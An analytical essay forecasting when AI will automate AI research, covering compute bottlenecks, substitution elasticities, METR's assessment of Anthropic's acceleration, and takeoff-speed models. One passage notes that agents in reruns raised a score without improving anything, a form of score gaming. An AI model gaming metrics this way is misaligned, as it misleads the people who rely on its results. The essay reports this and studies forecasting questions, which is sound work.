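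But the paradox doesn't indicate when AI will learn the skills that people find effortless. AI has already learned two of them, recognising faces and understanding speech. Another possible explanation for AI's skill at programming and mathematics is that computers can check the answers. Reinforcement learning requires a way to tell which attempts succeeded, so it is much harder to use when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as with a new research direction.

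Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not extend to tasks that are harder to check. A test of unusual machine-learning problems showed no acceleration, although there was too little early data to be sure.

Which explanation is right matters for the 2045 forecast. If AI lacks the remaining skills because evolution refined them, they may need far more computing power or new kinds of algorithm. If the problem is that the work lacks checkable answers, companies may be able to close the gap by building better ways to grade research, possibly using AI. It is hard to tell the two explanations apart with the evidence so far, because the skills that evolution refined are often also hard to grade.

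Longer tasks also take more resources to automate. An agent can finish thousands of ten-minute tasks, and learn from feedback on them, in the time one month-long project takes. Messy projects need more human checking.

Running the agents also costs more. In mid-August the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Udinmwen reports that by November some were using up to $23,000 a day. Over 250 working days that comes to about $5.8 million, more than most researchers earn. Such costs could delay automation, but probably not for long. If the computing power needed for a given result keeps falling 3.2-fold a year, as in the estimate Tadepalli used, work that cost $23,000 a day would cost about $2,200 two years later.

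### How quickly earlier gaps closed

Many gaps that once looked large have closed within a year or two. METR's measured time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. At Anthropic, the share of research work that Claude leads rose at least 26-fold in six months. If that share follows an S-shaped curve through 1% in February and 26% in August, it will pass 90% in February 2027. This projection assumes that AI can eventually lead all of the work, which Erdil and Narayanan doubt. Even at 100%, people would still be supervising the work.

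Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI R&D, but also call recent progress exceptionally fast and think current models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can do months-long research projects by mid-2028.

A company could also change its research to suit AI rather than automate it in its present form. Kirgis and colleagues list several cases in which agents beat human experts once they had a fixed score to improve, such as how efficiently a small language model trains. A laboratory could turn more of its questions into scores like this, with people choosing the scores and thousands of agents searching for ways to improve them. If agents chose worse experiments than people, they could partly compensate by running more, given enough computing power. AI companies are well placed to attempt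 this, since they know their own workflows in detail and can train their models on them.

Reorganising research around scores could speed it up a great deal before AI acquires good judgement. But someone has to choose scores that measure real progress, and the reruns in InnovationEval show how an agent can raise a score without improving anything. Until AI can choose the scores and catch the cheating, removing people would slow the research. So reorganisation is stronger evidence for early acceleration than for early full automation.

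### What AI researchers expected

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and most of the others were at universities. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI would first speed up programming, then handle parts of a project while people set the direction, and finally run the whole research cycle.

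One researcher at a leading company thought the steps would be close together, because a model that excelled at programming would need little more to be good at AI research. The 2026 project tests count against this, since their agents were very good at coding but did poor research. Another forecast has held up better. Four participants expected AI to progress from software tasks of an hour or two to research projects of 40 hours or more. METR's figure of 27 hours is most of the way to 40, though it comes from cleaner tasks than real research.

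Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers. Company researchers see unreleased models and internal results, but they also have money and careers invested in AI's success. The sample probably overrepresents people who take automated research seriously, because Field and colleagues recruited partly from authors and workshops concerned with self-improving AI, and only 25 of the 182 people they invited took part.

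The participants agreed much less about what would happen after AI could develop AI on its own. One professor expected that people would then be the bottleneck in research, and that companies would try to remove them "by all means".

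## Whether scarce computing power holds back automated researchers

Replacing people with AI would speed up research only if the AI systems had enough chips to test their ideas. The long-timelines argument is that they would not. A million AI researchers sharing today's experiment compute would think of more ideas and write code faster, but they would still have to wait for the same chips. Running them would also take computing power that could have gone to experiments.

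O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that scarce computing power is already holding back AI-assisted research. Engineers with AI can write and debug an experiment in hours instead of days, but they still need electricity, clean data and time on a cluster of chips to test whether the idea works.

AI already does part of the research work, and a strong speed-up from that would bring full automation closer. If the argument is right and a shortage of chips cancels most of the speed-up, the remaining tasks will take about as long to automate as they would have without AI's help.

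### Labour and compute in one formula

Economists describe such problems with a production function, which gives the output from any combination of inputs. The simplest is called Cobb-Douglas:

*R* = *L*^w × *E*^(1−w)

*R* is research effort, which drives software progress in the research growth equation. *L* is labour from people and AI, *E* is experiment compute, and *w* is the weight of labour, between 0 and 1. If today's labour and compute are both set to 1 and weighted equally (*w* = 0.5), ten times the labour with compute unchanged gives √10, or about 3.2, times the research effort. More labour always increases research effort, but each further gain takes a larger increase in labour.

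A more general version, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, allows for a stricter limit:

*R* = [*w* × *L*^ρ + (1−*w*) × *E*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

The new parameter, σ (sigma), is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company minimising its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. Inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. At exactly 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) compares strong complements to left and right shoes, since an extra left shoe is no use without an extra right one. Substitutes are like butter and margarine.

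If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1, and with equal weights the formula simplifies to

*R* = 2 / (1/*L* + 1/*E*)

Ten times the labour now multiplies research effort by 2/(0.1 + 1), or about 1.8. *R* can never exceed 2 unless compute grows too, however large *L* becomes.

| Elasticity (σ), equal weights | Effort with 2 times the labour | 10 times | 100 times | 10,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
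| 2 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | None |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If a million AI researchers joined 10,000 people and each did as much as a person, labour would rise about a hundredfold. Research effort would double if σ were 0.5 and rise tenfold if σ were 1. But if labour only doubled, research effort would rise by almost the same amount in both cases. The effect of a modest increase in labour therefore gives little information about the effect of a huge one.

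A hundredfold increase in *L* also requires more than a hundred times as many researchers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes between making every employee work faster (serial labour acceleration) and enlarging the staff. Faster work is worth much more than a proportionally larger staff, which has to coordinate and often duplicates effort. The formulas here measure labour in serial terms, so a million AI researchers might increase *L* by much less than a hundredfold.

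### Estimates of substitutability

Better researchers could partly make up for scarce compute by choosing experiments more carefully or trying ideas on small models first. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far researchers can substitute for compute. Their data were 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. If a company can easily replace researchers with chips, it should buy many more chips per researcher as chips get cheaper relative to researchers' pay.

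The two models gave very different answers. The first treated all research compute alike and gave a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. Compute had become much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies had bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose.

The second model assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the leading models, so it counted how many such experiments a company could afford. As models grew, the cost of each experiment rose faster than pay, yet companies still spent a growing share on compute. This gave an elasticity (σ) of −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

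Which model to use depends on whether small experiments remain informative as the leading AI systems grow. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage increased with scale, so a small test would have greatly understated it. This is some evidence that small experiments don't remain informative. But companies can run small experiments at several sizes and extrapolate, as Gundlach's team did.

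The data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which probably helps explain why the second model fits the data so closely. The first model has a problem too, because allowing for training compute changed its estimate, which should not have happened if the model were correct.

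In their model, a σ below 1 also prevents a software intelligence explosion after full automation, unless ideas get easier to find as AI improves, which they consider implausible.

In July 2026, Kwa estimated σ for a different pair of inputs, coding and the rest of a researcher's job. In the second quarter, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that coding once took half their time. If coding and other work were perfect complements, their code output could at most have doubled, because researchers would have spent the time they saved on the other work. With a σ of 0.3, an eightfold rise would require AI to make coding 114 times faster and researchers to spend only 3.5% of their time on it. Kwa found that implausible and concluded that σ was at least 0.5.

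The same calculation gives a labour uplift of about 2.5 to 2.8 from coding agents alone. But much of the extra code could be verbose or barely useful, and correcting for verbosity lowers the estimate to about two. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion. The calculation also can't show how well labour replaces compute, because compute isn't one of its two inputs.

Forecasters have had to rely largely on judgement. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses a Cobb-Douglas formula that gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45. He also thinks a labour weight of 0.3 or 0.7 is somewhat plausible. He expects the formula to work for increases of up to about thirtyfold but is less sure about larger ones.

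Some recent models leave the elasticity open. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats shortages of human labour, experiment compute, training compute and the computing power that runs automated researchers as separate possible bottlenecks. Tadepalli left experiment compute out of his October model of an intelligence explosion, though he acknowledged it could be a strong complement to labour. He estimated that software efficiency doubles slightly more than once each time research labour doubles, but because of that omission, the estimate doesn't show that AI could keep accelerating on a fixed supply of chips.

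### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment, published on November 5, 2026, is the main real-world test of the bottleneck argument. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw scores for unreleased models but did not test those models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models for the work.

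METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had made about as much progress on benchmarks in a year as in the previous two years.

That interval understates the uncertainty. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most fitted about equally well. Taking its unpublished evidence into account, most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but METR said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have been surprising either.

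When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR said the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the first explanation is right, part of Anthropic's apparent acceleration comes from a starting point that was too low.

Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found no shortage of computing power or data holding back Anthropic's progress. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration in that progress. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but called this figure substantially uncertain. Other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. AI was still not making "highly significant and fully autonomous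 contributions" to the most important parts of training, so the speed-up came mostly from AI helping people.

Readers can't check the findings that matter most for the bottleneck argument. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, saying it could help other developers go faster. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

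There is some evidence that Anthropic had been understating the speed-up. In August it said publicly that AI was making research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, it put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

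Other doubts concern the measurement. Anthropic made relatively slow progress before late 2025, which could exaggerate the later rise, and its models are approaching the top scores on many of the benchmarks. The data from public models alone could also fit a single jump when the Mythos model arrived, followed by progress at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the newer internal models rule out that explanation. They do make it less likely, but a year of data is still a short time to establish a new trend.

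The index also covers only well-specified tasks, so the acceleration might not extend to open-ended research.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

If research needs both labour and compute, AI must speed up the labour by much more than it speeds up overall progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated by how much. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her calculation has three steps, each with its own assumptions:

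1. If training compute is growing no faster than before, software has to supply all of the acceleration. She assumes that software efficiency would have to grow about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double, and widens the range to 2 to 3 because AI may not have caused all of it.
2. Labour and experiment compute matter equally, in a Cobb-Douglas formula, and experiment compute has not accelerated. The labour uplift is then the square of the software speed-up, or about four- to ninefold.
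3. Ideas get harder to find. Several months of faster progress have used up easy ideas sooner, while the human staff has kept growing at about its old rate. Keeping up the faster pace therefore takes a larger uplift than starting it did, so she rounds up to about tenfold.

Cotra uses "tenfold uplift" to mean that research proceeds as if everyone at Anthropic could think, read, type and do everything else ten times faster. She doubts that the company could have achieved the same speed-up through hiring, no matter how many people it added.

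The first step depends on how much progress normally comes from software. If the share is two thirds, as Greenblatt assumes, software must improve 2.5 times as fast to double overall progress. If it is half, software must improve three times as fast. With Greenblatt's weights, doubling overall progress requires a labour uplift of about 5.3, while he understands the AI Futures Project's model to require about eight. Anthropic's estimate in April implied about 40, which Greenblatt thought was far too high.

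The table shows Cotra's first two steps recalculated with METR's range of estimates, assuming that AI caused 80% of the acceleration and that two thirds of progress normally comes from software.

| Overall pace compared with before | Software speed-up due to AI | Labour uplift if labour's weight is 0.7 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 times | 2.2 times | 3.1 | 4.8 | 14 |
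| 3 times | 3.4 times | 5.7 | 12 | 59 |

METR's central estimate gives about a fivefold uplift with equal weights. The range includes both twofold and tenfold uplifts, and the result depends about as much on the weight given to labour as on the measured acceleration.

Cotra points out that tenfold is close to what Anthropic's staff reported. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji reactions, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because its sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. In a 2025 METR experiment, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%.

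Outside estimates from earlier in 2026 were also much lower. When Anthropic reported in April that its staff put their productivity gain at fourfold, Greenblatt guessed about 1.55-fold. In August, Kokotajlo estimated a gain of about twofold for coding. These forecasters did not have METR's access, so they may have been wrong. But if they were roughly right, a tenfold uplift by October would have required an extremely sudden improvement.

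### Limits that could still bind

Davidson concludes that METR's result rules out strong versions of the bottleneck argument. In those versions, if labour grows faster but compute doesn't, progress continues at about the pace compute allows. At Anthropic, labour seems to have accelerated without compute holding it back, and progress doubled.

The formulas support Davidson's conclusion if experiment compute did not also accelerate. METR's central estimate implies that AI has made software progress 2.2 times as fast. With a σ of 0.5 and equal weights, no amount of extra labour could make it more than twice as fast. But at the low end of METR's range, software progress is only about 1.4 times as fast, which is possible with a σ of 0.5 and a labour uplift of just over two. Davidson's conclusion therefore depends on Anthropic's progress having roughly doubled, as METR thinks.

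Davidson doesn't think the result rules out limits that take effect later, which he has always considered the most plausible kind. If σ is 0.7, labour would have to be 7.3 times as productive to make software progress 2.2 times as fast, compared with 4.8 times under Cobb-Douglas. Nobody has measured the uplift well enough to tell which is right. But with a σ of 0.7, software progress on the same chips could never go more than five times as fast, while Cobb-Douglas implies no limit.

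Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes the most important objection to treating the doubling as a test of the bottleneck argument. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but compute for experiments could still have grown faster. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more chips, because they have more ideas to test.

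Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's weights to divide the acceleration between labour and compute. If AI makes labour *K* times as productive and the company increases experiment compute by the same factor, research effort also rises by a factor of *K*, with 55% of the gain coming from labour and 45% from compute. Splitting METR's 80% this way means 44% of the acceleration comes from AI's labour, 36% from extra compute and the remaining 20% from other causes.

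If this is what happened, METR's result is almost no evidence about σ. When labour and compute both rise 2.2-fold, the CES formula gives a 2.2-fold increase in research effort whatever the value of σ. Labour would need to be only 2.2 times as productive, rather than the five to ten times that Cotra's method suggests, which would also be closer to Kwa's estimate.

The interviews fit Tadepalli's explanation fairly well. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led them to try far more. Another said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code", according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post. More experiments usually need more computing power, although researchers could have made each one smaller.

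Tadepalli has not shown that Anthropic gave its researchers so much more compute. Experiment compute was already growing quickly before October 2025, and that growth contributed to the old rate of progress. To explain the acceleration, experiment compute would have had to reach about 2.2 times the level it was already on track for. The calculation also assumes that each extra unit of compute costs the same, but the cost rises as the company buys more chips or takes more away from training and customers. Barlark reports that for AI to be credited with METR's full 80%, the cost of an extra unit would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling of experiment compute.

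Anthropic has proposed that companies publish how they allocate their compute, which could settle much of this. Figures going back to 2024 would show whether the compute used for experiments accelerated along with progress. If it did not, Davidson's reading would be much stronger.

If scarce computing power did hold back automated researchers, Anthropic could keep up the acceleration only while it could find more chips for experiments. Moving chips from training would help only up to a point. In 2024, OpenAI reportedly used three times as much compute for training as for research. At that ratio, moving all the training compute to research would quadruple experiment compute once and leave nothing for training the next model. After that, experiment compute could grow only as fast as the company's total supply, unless the company also took chips away from customers.

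### What a compute limit means for the date

Even a severe compute bottleneck would not stop research while the supply of chips was growing. With a σ of 0.5 and unlimited AI labour, research effort would be twice what it would be with today's balance of labour to compute. It would then grow as fast as experiment compute, which would still be rapid at 2.5-fold a year. A shortage of compute would delay full automation until 2045 only if chip supplies also grew much more slowly than they do now, or if the remaining research tasks were very hard to automate.

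A compute bottleneck could make full automation easier to reach by Cotra's 25% threshold for the loss from removing people. Suppose AI can do every research task, labour is ten times today's level, and people supply half of it. Removing them would reduce progress by 29% under Cobb-Douglas with equal weights, but by only 8% if σ were 0.5, because losing labour matters less when chips are the main constraint. The company could then have fully automated research that was only modestly faster than before.

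This holds only if AI chooses experiments as well as people do. A company with few chips loses more from each badly chosen experiment, and research taste is one of the abilities in which its human staff may still be better than AI. The company would then have a reason to keep people choosing the experiments even after AI had taken over the coding and most of the analysis.

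## How likely a slow takeoff is

Forecasters use "slow takeoff" to mean two things. One is gradual automation, in which AI does a little more of the research each year until it does all of it. The other is gradual improvement after full automation, in which AI takes years or decades to go from matching human researchers to far exceeding them. Gradual automation makes the date of full automation earlier, but the later improvement can't change that date because it only starts afterwards.

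### Gradual automation and the date

Suppose the remaining work would take 19 years, from late 2026 to 2045, at the pace of research before AI began to help. If AI doubles that pace and its contribution then stops growing, the work will end in 2036, after nine and a half years. If the pace instead continues to double every five years after that first doubling, the work will end around the start of 2033. To last until 2045 despite AI's help, the work would have to amount to 38 years at the old pace if AI's contribution stopped growing, and nearly 190 years if the pace kept doubling.

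METR's central estimate for Anthropic is already close to a doubling. According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Progress meets the threshold when it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already crossed it.

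A forecaster who expects step-by-step automation of AI research to last until 2045 has to explain why each step won't speed up the next. Erdil argued that shortages of compute for experiments and real-world data would cancel most of that speedup until AI had automated much of the economy.

Some published estimates of takeoff speed also cover part of the period before full automation. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson measures takeoff from when AI could readily do 20% of the economy's tasks to when it could do all of them. He put about 15% on this taking less than a year even if AI improved without sudden jumps. His figure is therefore not an estimate of the chance that AI will far exceed human researchers within a year of matching them.

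The two kinds of slowness are separate but share some causes. If extra research labour adds little to progress, partly automated research will bring the date forward less, and AI will also improve more slowly once it does all the research.

### The feedback loop with a fixed number of chips

After full automation, better software allows a company to run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers improve the software further. The research growth equation describes this loop:

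d*A*/d*t* = δ × *R*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

If the chips are fixed and research depends only on labour, doubling software efficiency *A* doubles the number of AI researchers, so research effort *R* is proportional to *A*. Substituting *A* for *R*, and combining the constants into *c*, gives

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^(1+λ−β)

The percentage growth rate is then *c* × *A*^(λ−β). Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last.

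If λ is 1, this factor equals 2^(1/*r* − 1). With an *r* of 1.4, each doubling takes 0.82 times as long as the last, and with an *r* of 0.7 it takes 1.35 times as long. Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1, so the evidence is consistent with doubling times getting either shorter or longer.

The table shows the gain in software efficiency over five years if the first doubling takes six months. In the last two rows, AI can use its improvements only when the company finishes a new model.

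| Case | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.7 | 3.4 times | 7.6 times | 14 times | 33 times |
| *r* = 1 | 4 times | 16 times | 64 times | 1,000 times |
| *r* = 1.4 | 4.8 times | 85 times | No finite value | No finite value |
| *r* = 1.4, a new model every three months | 3.4 times | 19 times | 260 times | Billions |
| *r* = 1.4, a new model every year | 2.3 times | 5.8 times | 18 times | 360 times |

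With an *r* of 0.7, progress slows but never stops. By the end of the fifth year, the next doubling takes more than two years.

With an *r* of 1.4, successive doublings take 6, 4.9, 4.0, 3.3 months and so on. Infinitely many of them add up to 33 months, at which point the equation gives infinite efficiency. Physical limits would stop real software from reaching this, but the equation could still be a good guide to the years before that.

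In their paper on the intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues did the same calculation with a λ of 1.40, a β of 1.01 and a first doubling of 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last, and progress is ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half. But a λ of 1.40 is implausibly high. With the same *r*, reaching that speed takes about two years if λ is 1 and nearly four if λ is 0.5.

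A value of *r* only slightly above 1 would speed up progress only slowly. With Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07 and a first doubling that takes six months, progress would take about ten years to become ten times as fast. By then, software would be about two quadrillion times as efficient, and physical limits would probably have stopped progress long before that point.

Growth can also accelerate and still be slow. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives the human population as an example. It took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years.

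### The jump at the start

Takeoff speed also depends on how much faster research becomes as soon as AI can do all of it. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models this initial speed-up as a separate quantity. If progress immediately became five times as fast, each period in the first three rows of the table would be a fifth as long. Even with an *r* of 0.7, efficiency would rise 33-fold in the first year. A company could therefore have a fast takeoff without a self-sustaining loop, though progress would slow afterwards.

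The initial workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes) a day. In one set of research tests, models used an average of about 500,000 tokens per run, with runs lasting up to eight hours. If one run is equivalent to a researcher's working day, OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, and assume that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

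Scarce experiment compute and duplicated work would make the initial speed-up far smaller than those numbers suggest, and it could be modest.

The jump could be larger if full automation comes late. On the middle path for growth in computing power, companies would buy 500 times as much in 2045 as in 2026. They could then run hundreds of times as many copies of the first AI able to do all the research as they could today. Slow growth in computing power makes late automation more likely, but it would not guarantee a slow takeoff.

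### How long each cycle takes

The differential equation treats research as continuous, as if AI could use each improvement immediately. In practice, a company often has to train a new model first. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls the time for one trip round the feedback loop the "generation time". If this time can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of improvements can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so capability can't become infinite by then.

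Ord uses a thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff to show what infinite growth requires. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after takes six months, and computing speed becomes infinite after four years. For this to happen, the time needed to design and build new chips would have to shrink towards zero.

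A minimum generation time doesn't by itself make takeoff slow. In the table, a company that trains a new model every three months falls well behind one that improves its software continuously at first, but its software still improves by a factor of billions in five years. With annual models, the five-year gain is only 360-fold, less than continuous improvement would achieve with an *r* of 1.

Large training runs can take three months or more, so this delay is significant. Companies can avoid part of it by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training run, or by finding ways to train new models faster. Nobody has measured how much of the delay these methods can avoid. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a review of research on AI that improves itself, points out that a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily make the next one arrive sooner, and that checking improvements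 may take more resources over time.

### More chips, and chips for experiments

So far the number of chips has been fixed. If a company keeps adding chips, it can run more AI researchers even when its software isn't improving, and it can also run more experiments. Under a Cobb-Douglas formula in which labour has weight *w*, software efficiency eventually settles into a steady rate of growth:

growth rate of *A* = [*r* / (1 − *r* × *w*)] × growth rate of computing power

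This holds if *r* × *w* is below 1. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even without new chips. The table gives the long-run growth in software efficiency for the same two values of *r*. For comparison, a common estimate of today's growth is threefold a year.

| Case | Chips fixed | Computing power grows 35% a year | Computing power grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.7, labour and experiment compute equally important | Slows down | 1.4 times a year | 2.7 times a year |
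| *r* = 0.7, only labour matters | Slows down | 2.0 times a year | 8.5 times a year |
| *r* = 1.4, labour and experiment compute equally important | Slows down | 4.1 times a year | 72 times a year |
| *r* = 1.4, only labour matters | Accelerates | Accelerates | Accelerates |

Scarce chips can turn an accelerating loop into one that slows down. With an *r* of 1.4 and a fixed number of chips, each doubling takes 0.82 times as long as the last if only labour matters, but 1.16 times as long if experiments matter equally. Under a stricter limit, where extra labour eventually adds nothing, each doubling would take about 1.6 times as long as the last.

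Growing computing power makes a slow takeoff less likely. If software efficiency rose 72-fold every year, most people would call that a fast takeoff, even though the loop could not sustain itself without new chips. So an *r* below 1, or a severe need for experiment compute, isn't enough to make takeoff slow while the supply of chips keeps growing at its recent rate. The slow cases mostly combine a weak loop with slow growth in the chip supply.

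In *Speed-up calculator*, Davidson estimates how much faster progress would be after full automation if the feedback loop did not sustain itself and computing power kept growing at a constant rate. In his model, growth in computing power increases the number and quality of AI researchers faster than companies have been hiring people, and the feedback loop then multiplies the gain by 1/(1 − *r*), where *r* counts only the return to labour. With his best guesses, software progress becomes 3.3 times as fast. If software accounts for half of all AI progress, overall progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast.

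METR's central estimate is that Anthropic has nearly reached that speed-up already, with people still supervising the research, so Davidson's guesses may be too low. But part of Anthropic's gain could be temporary, because a one-time increase in labour speeds up progress for a while even if labour then grows no faster than before.

### Published probabilities

Forecasters have estimated the chance of several different events, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

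| Source | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil, April 2025 | Within ten years, algorithmic progress is ten times as fast for at least a few consecutive months, while the stock of computing power no more than doubles | About 10% |
| METR pilot, 2025: 8 experts | Before 2029, effective compute grows at least as much in two years as it did from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024 | 20% (median) |
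| METR pilot, 2025: 10 superforecasters | Same event | 8% (median) |
| Davidson and colleagues, March 2025 | After full automation, AI's improvements to software are enough on their own to make progress accelerate | About 50% |
| Same | AI's improvements to software and chip technology are enough together | About 75% |
| Same | AI and robots also build the chips, and all three are enough together | About 90% |

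Erdil's 10% accounts for the chance that AI won't be able to do the research by 2035. He wrote that a software intelligence explosion would be about as likely as not if his arguments against it failed, so his estimate implies about a one in five chance that they fail. Most of his 10% should also fall within his 30% chance that AI automates all remote work by 2035, since an explosion would probably lead to that quickly. The chance of an explosion would then be roughly one in three if full automation came early, not far from the even odds that Davidson and colleagues gave.

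Davidson and colleagues' estimates assume that no regulation or other human choice slows AI down, so they say the overall chance of acceleration is lower than their estimates. Their higher probabilities also allow for much slower feedback. Because new chips take years to produce, progress driven mainly by AI-built chips could accelerate and still count as a slow takeoff.

### The acceleration survey

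In their pilot, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants about a threefold increase in the pace of AI progress, meaning that the relative increase in effective compute over some two-year period ending before 2029 would match that of the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute includes spending on chips and improvements made by people, so this could happen without an intelligence explosion. Participants thought that faster progress in post-training was the most likely cause and that a large acceleration in physical computing power was unlikely.

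They also estimated how likely the acceleration would be if AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, raised their median from 8% to 18%, while the experts raised theirs only from 20% to 20.5%. But if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the expert forecasters thought the acceleration more likely than not, though some superforecasters were much more sceptical.

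The survey had only 18 participants, and METR warns that some medians are fragile because participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The 20% and 8% also now look too low because participants gave them in 2025, before most of the acceleration at Anthropic. The event would still require the faster pace to average three times the 2018–2024 rate over two full years.

### Forecasts of a fast takeoff

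*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gave a median estimate of about one year from a superhuman coder to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at every mental task. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that training compute would not increase. They first estimated how long people would need for each stage without AI, and then how much AI would speed up the work.

| Stage | Time for people alone (median) | Speed-up from AI, from start to end of stage |
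|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap | 5 to 25 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher to one vastly better than any person | 19 years | 25 to 250 times |
| Vastly better AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times |

Their definition of a superhuman AI researcher was stricter than the SAR milestone. The AI had to match the best human researcher while working 30 times as fast, and the company had to be able to run 30 times as many copies as it had human researchers.

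The result depends on speed-ups that nobody has observed. If the AI researchers at the start of the second stage made progress five times as fast instead of 25, and that speed-up stayed constant, the stage would take nearly four years. Assuming a superhuman coder in March 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave an 80% range for superintelligence from June 2027 to some time after 2100. So even this fast-takeoff forecast included at least a 10% chance that the process would take more than 70 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland later added that their forecast relied substantially on intuition, because there wasn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

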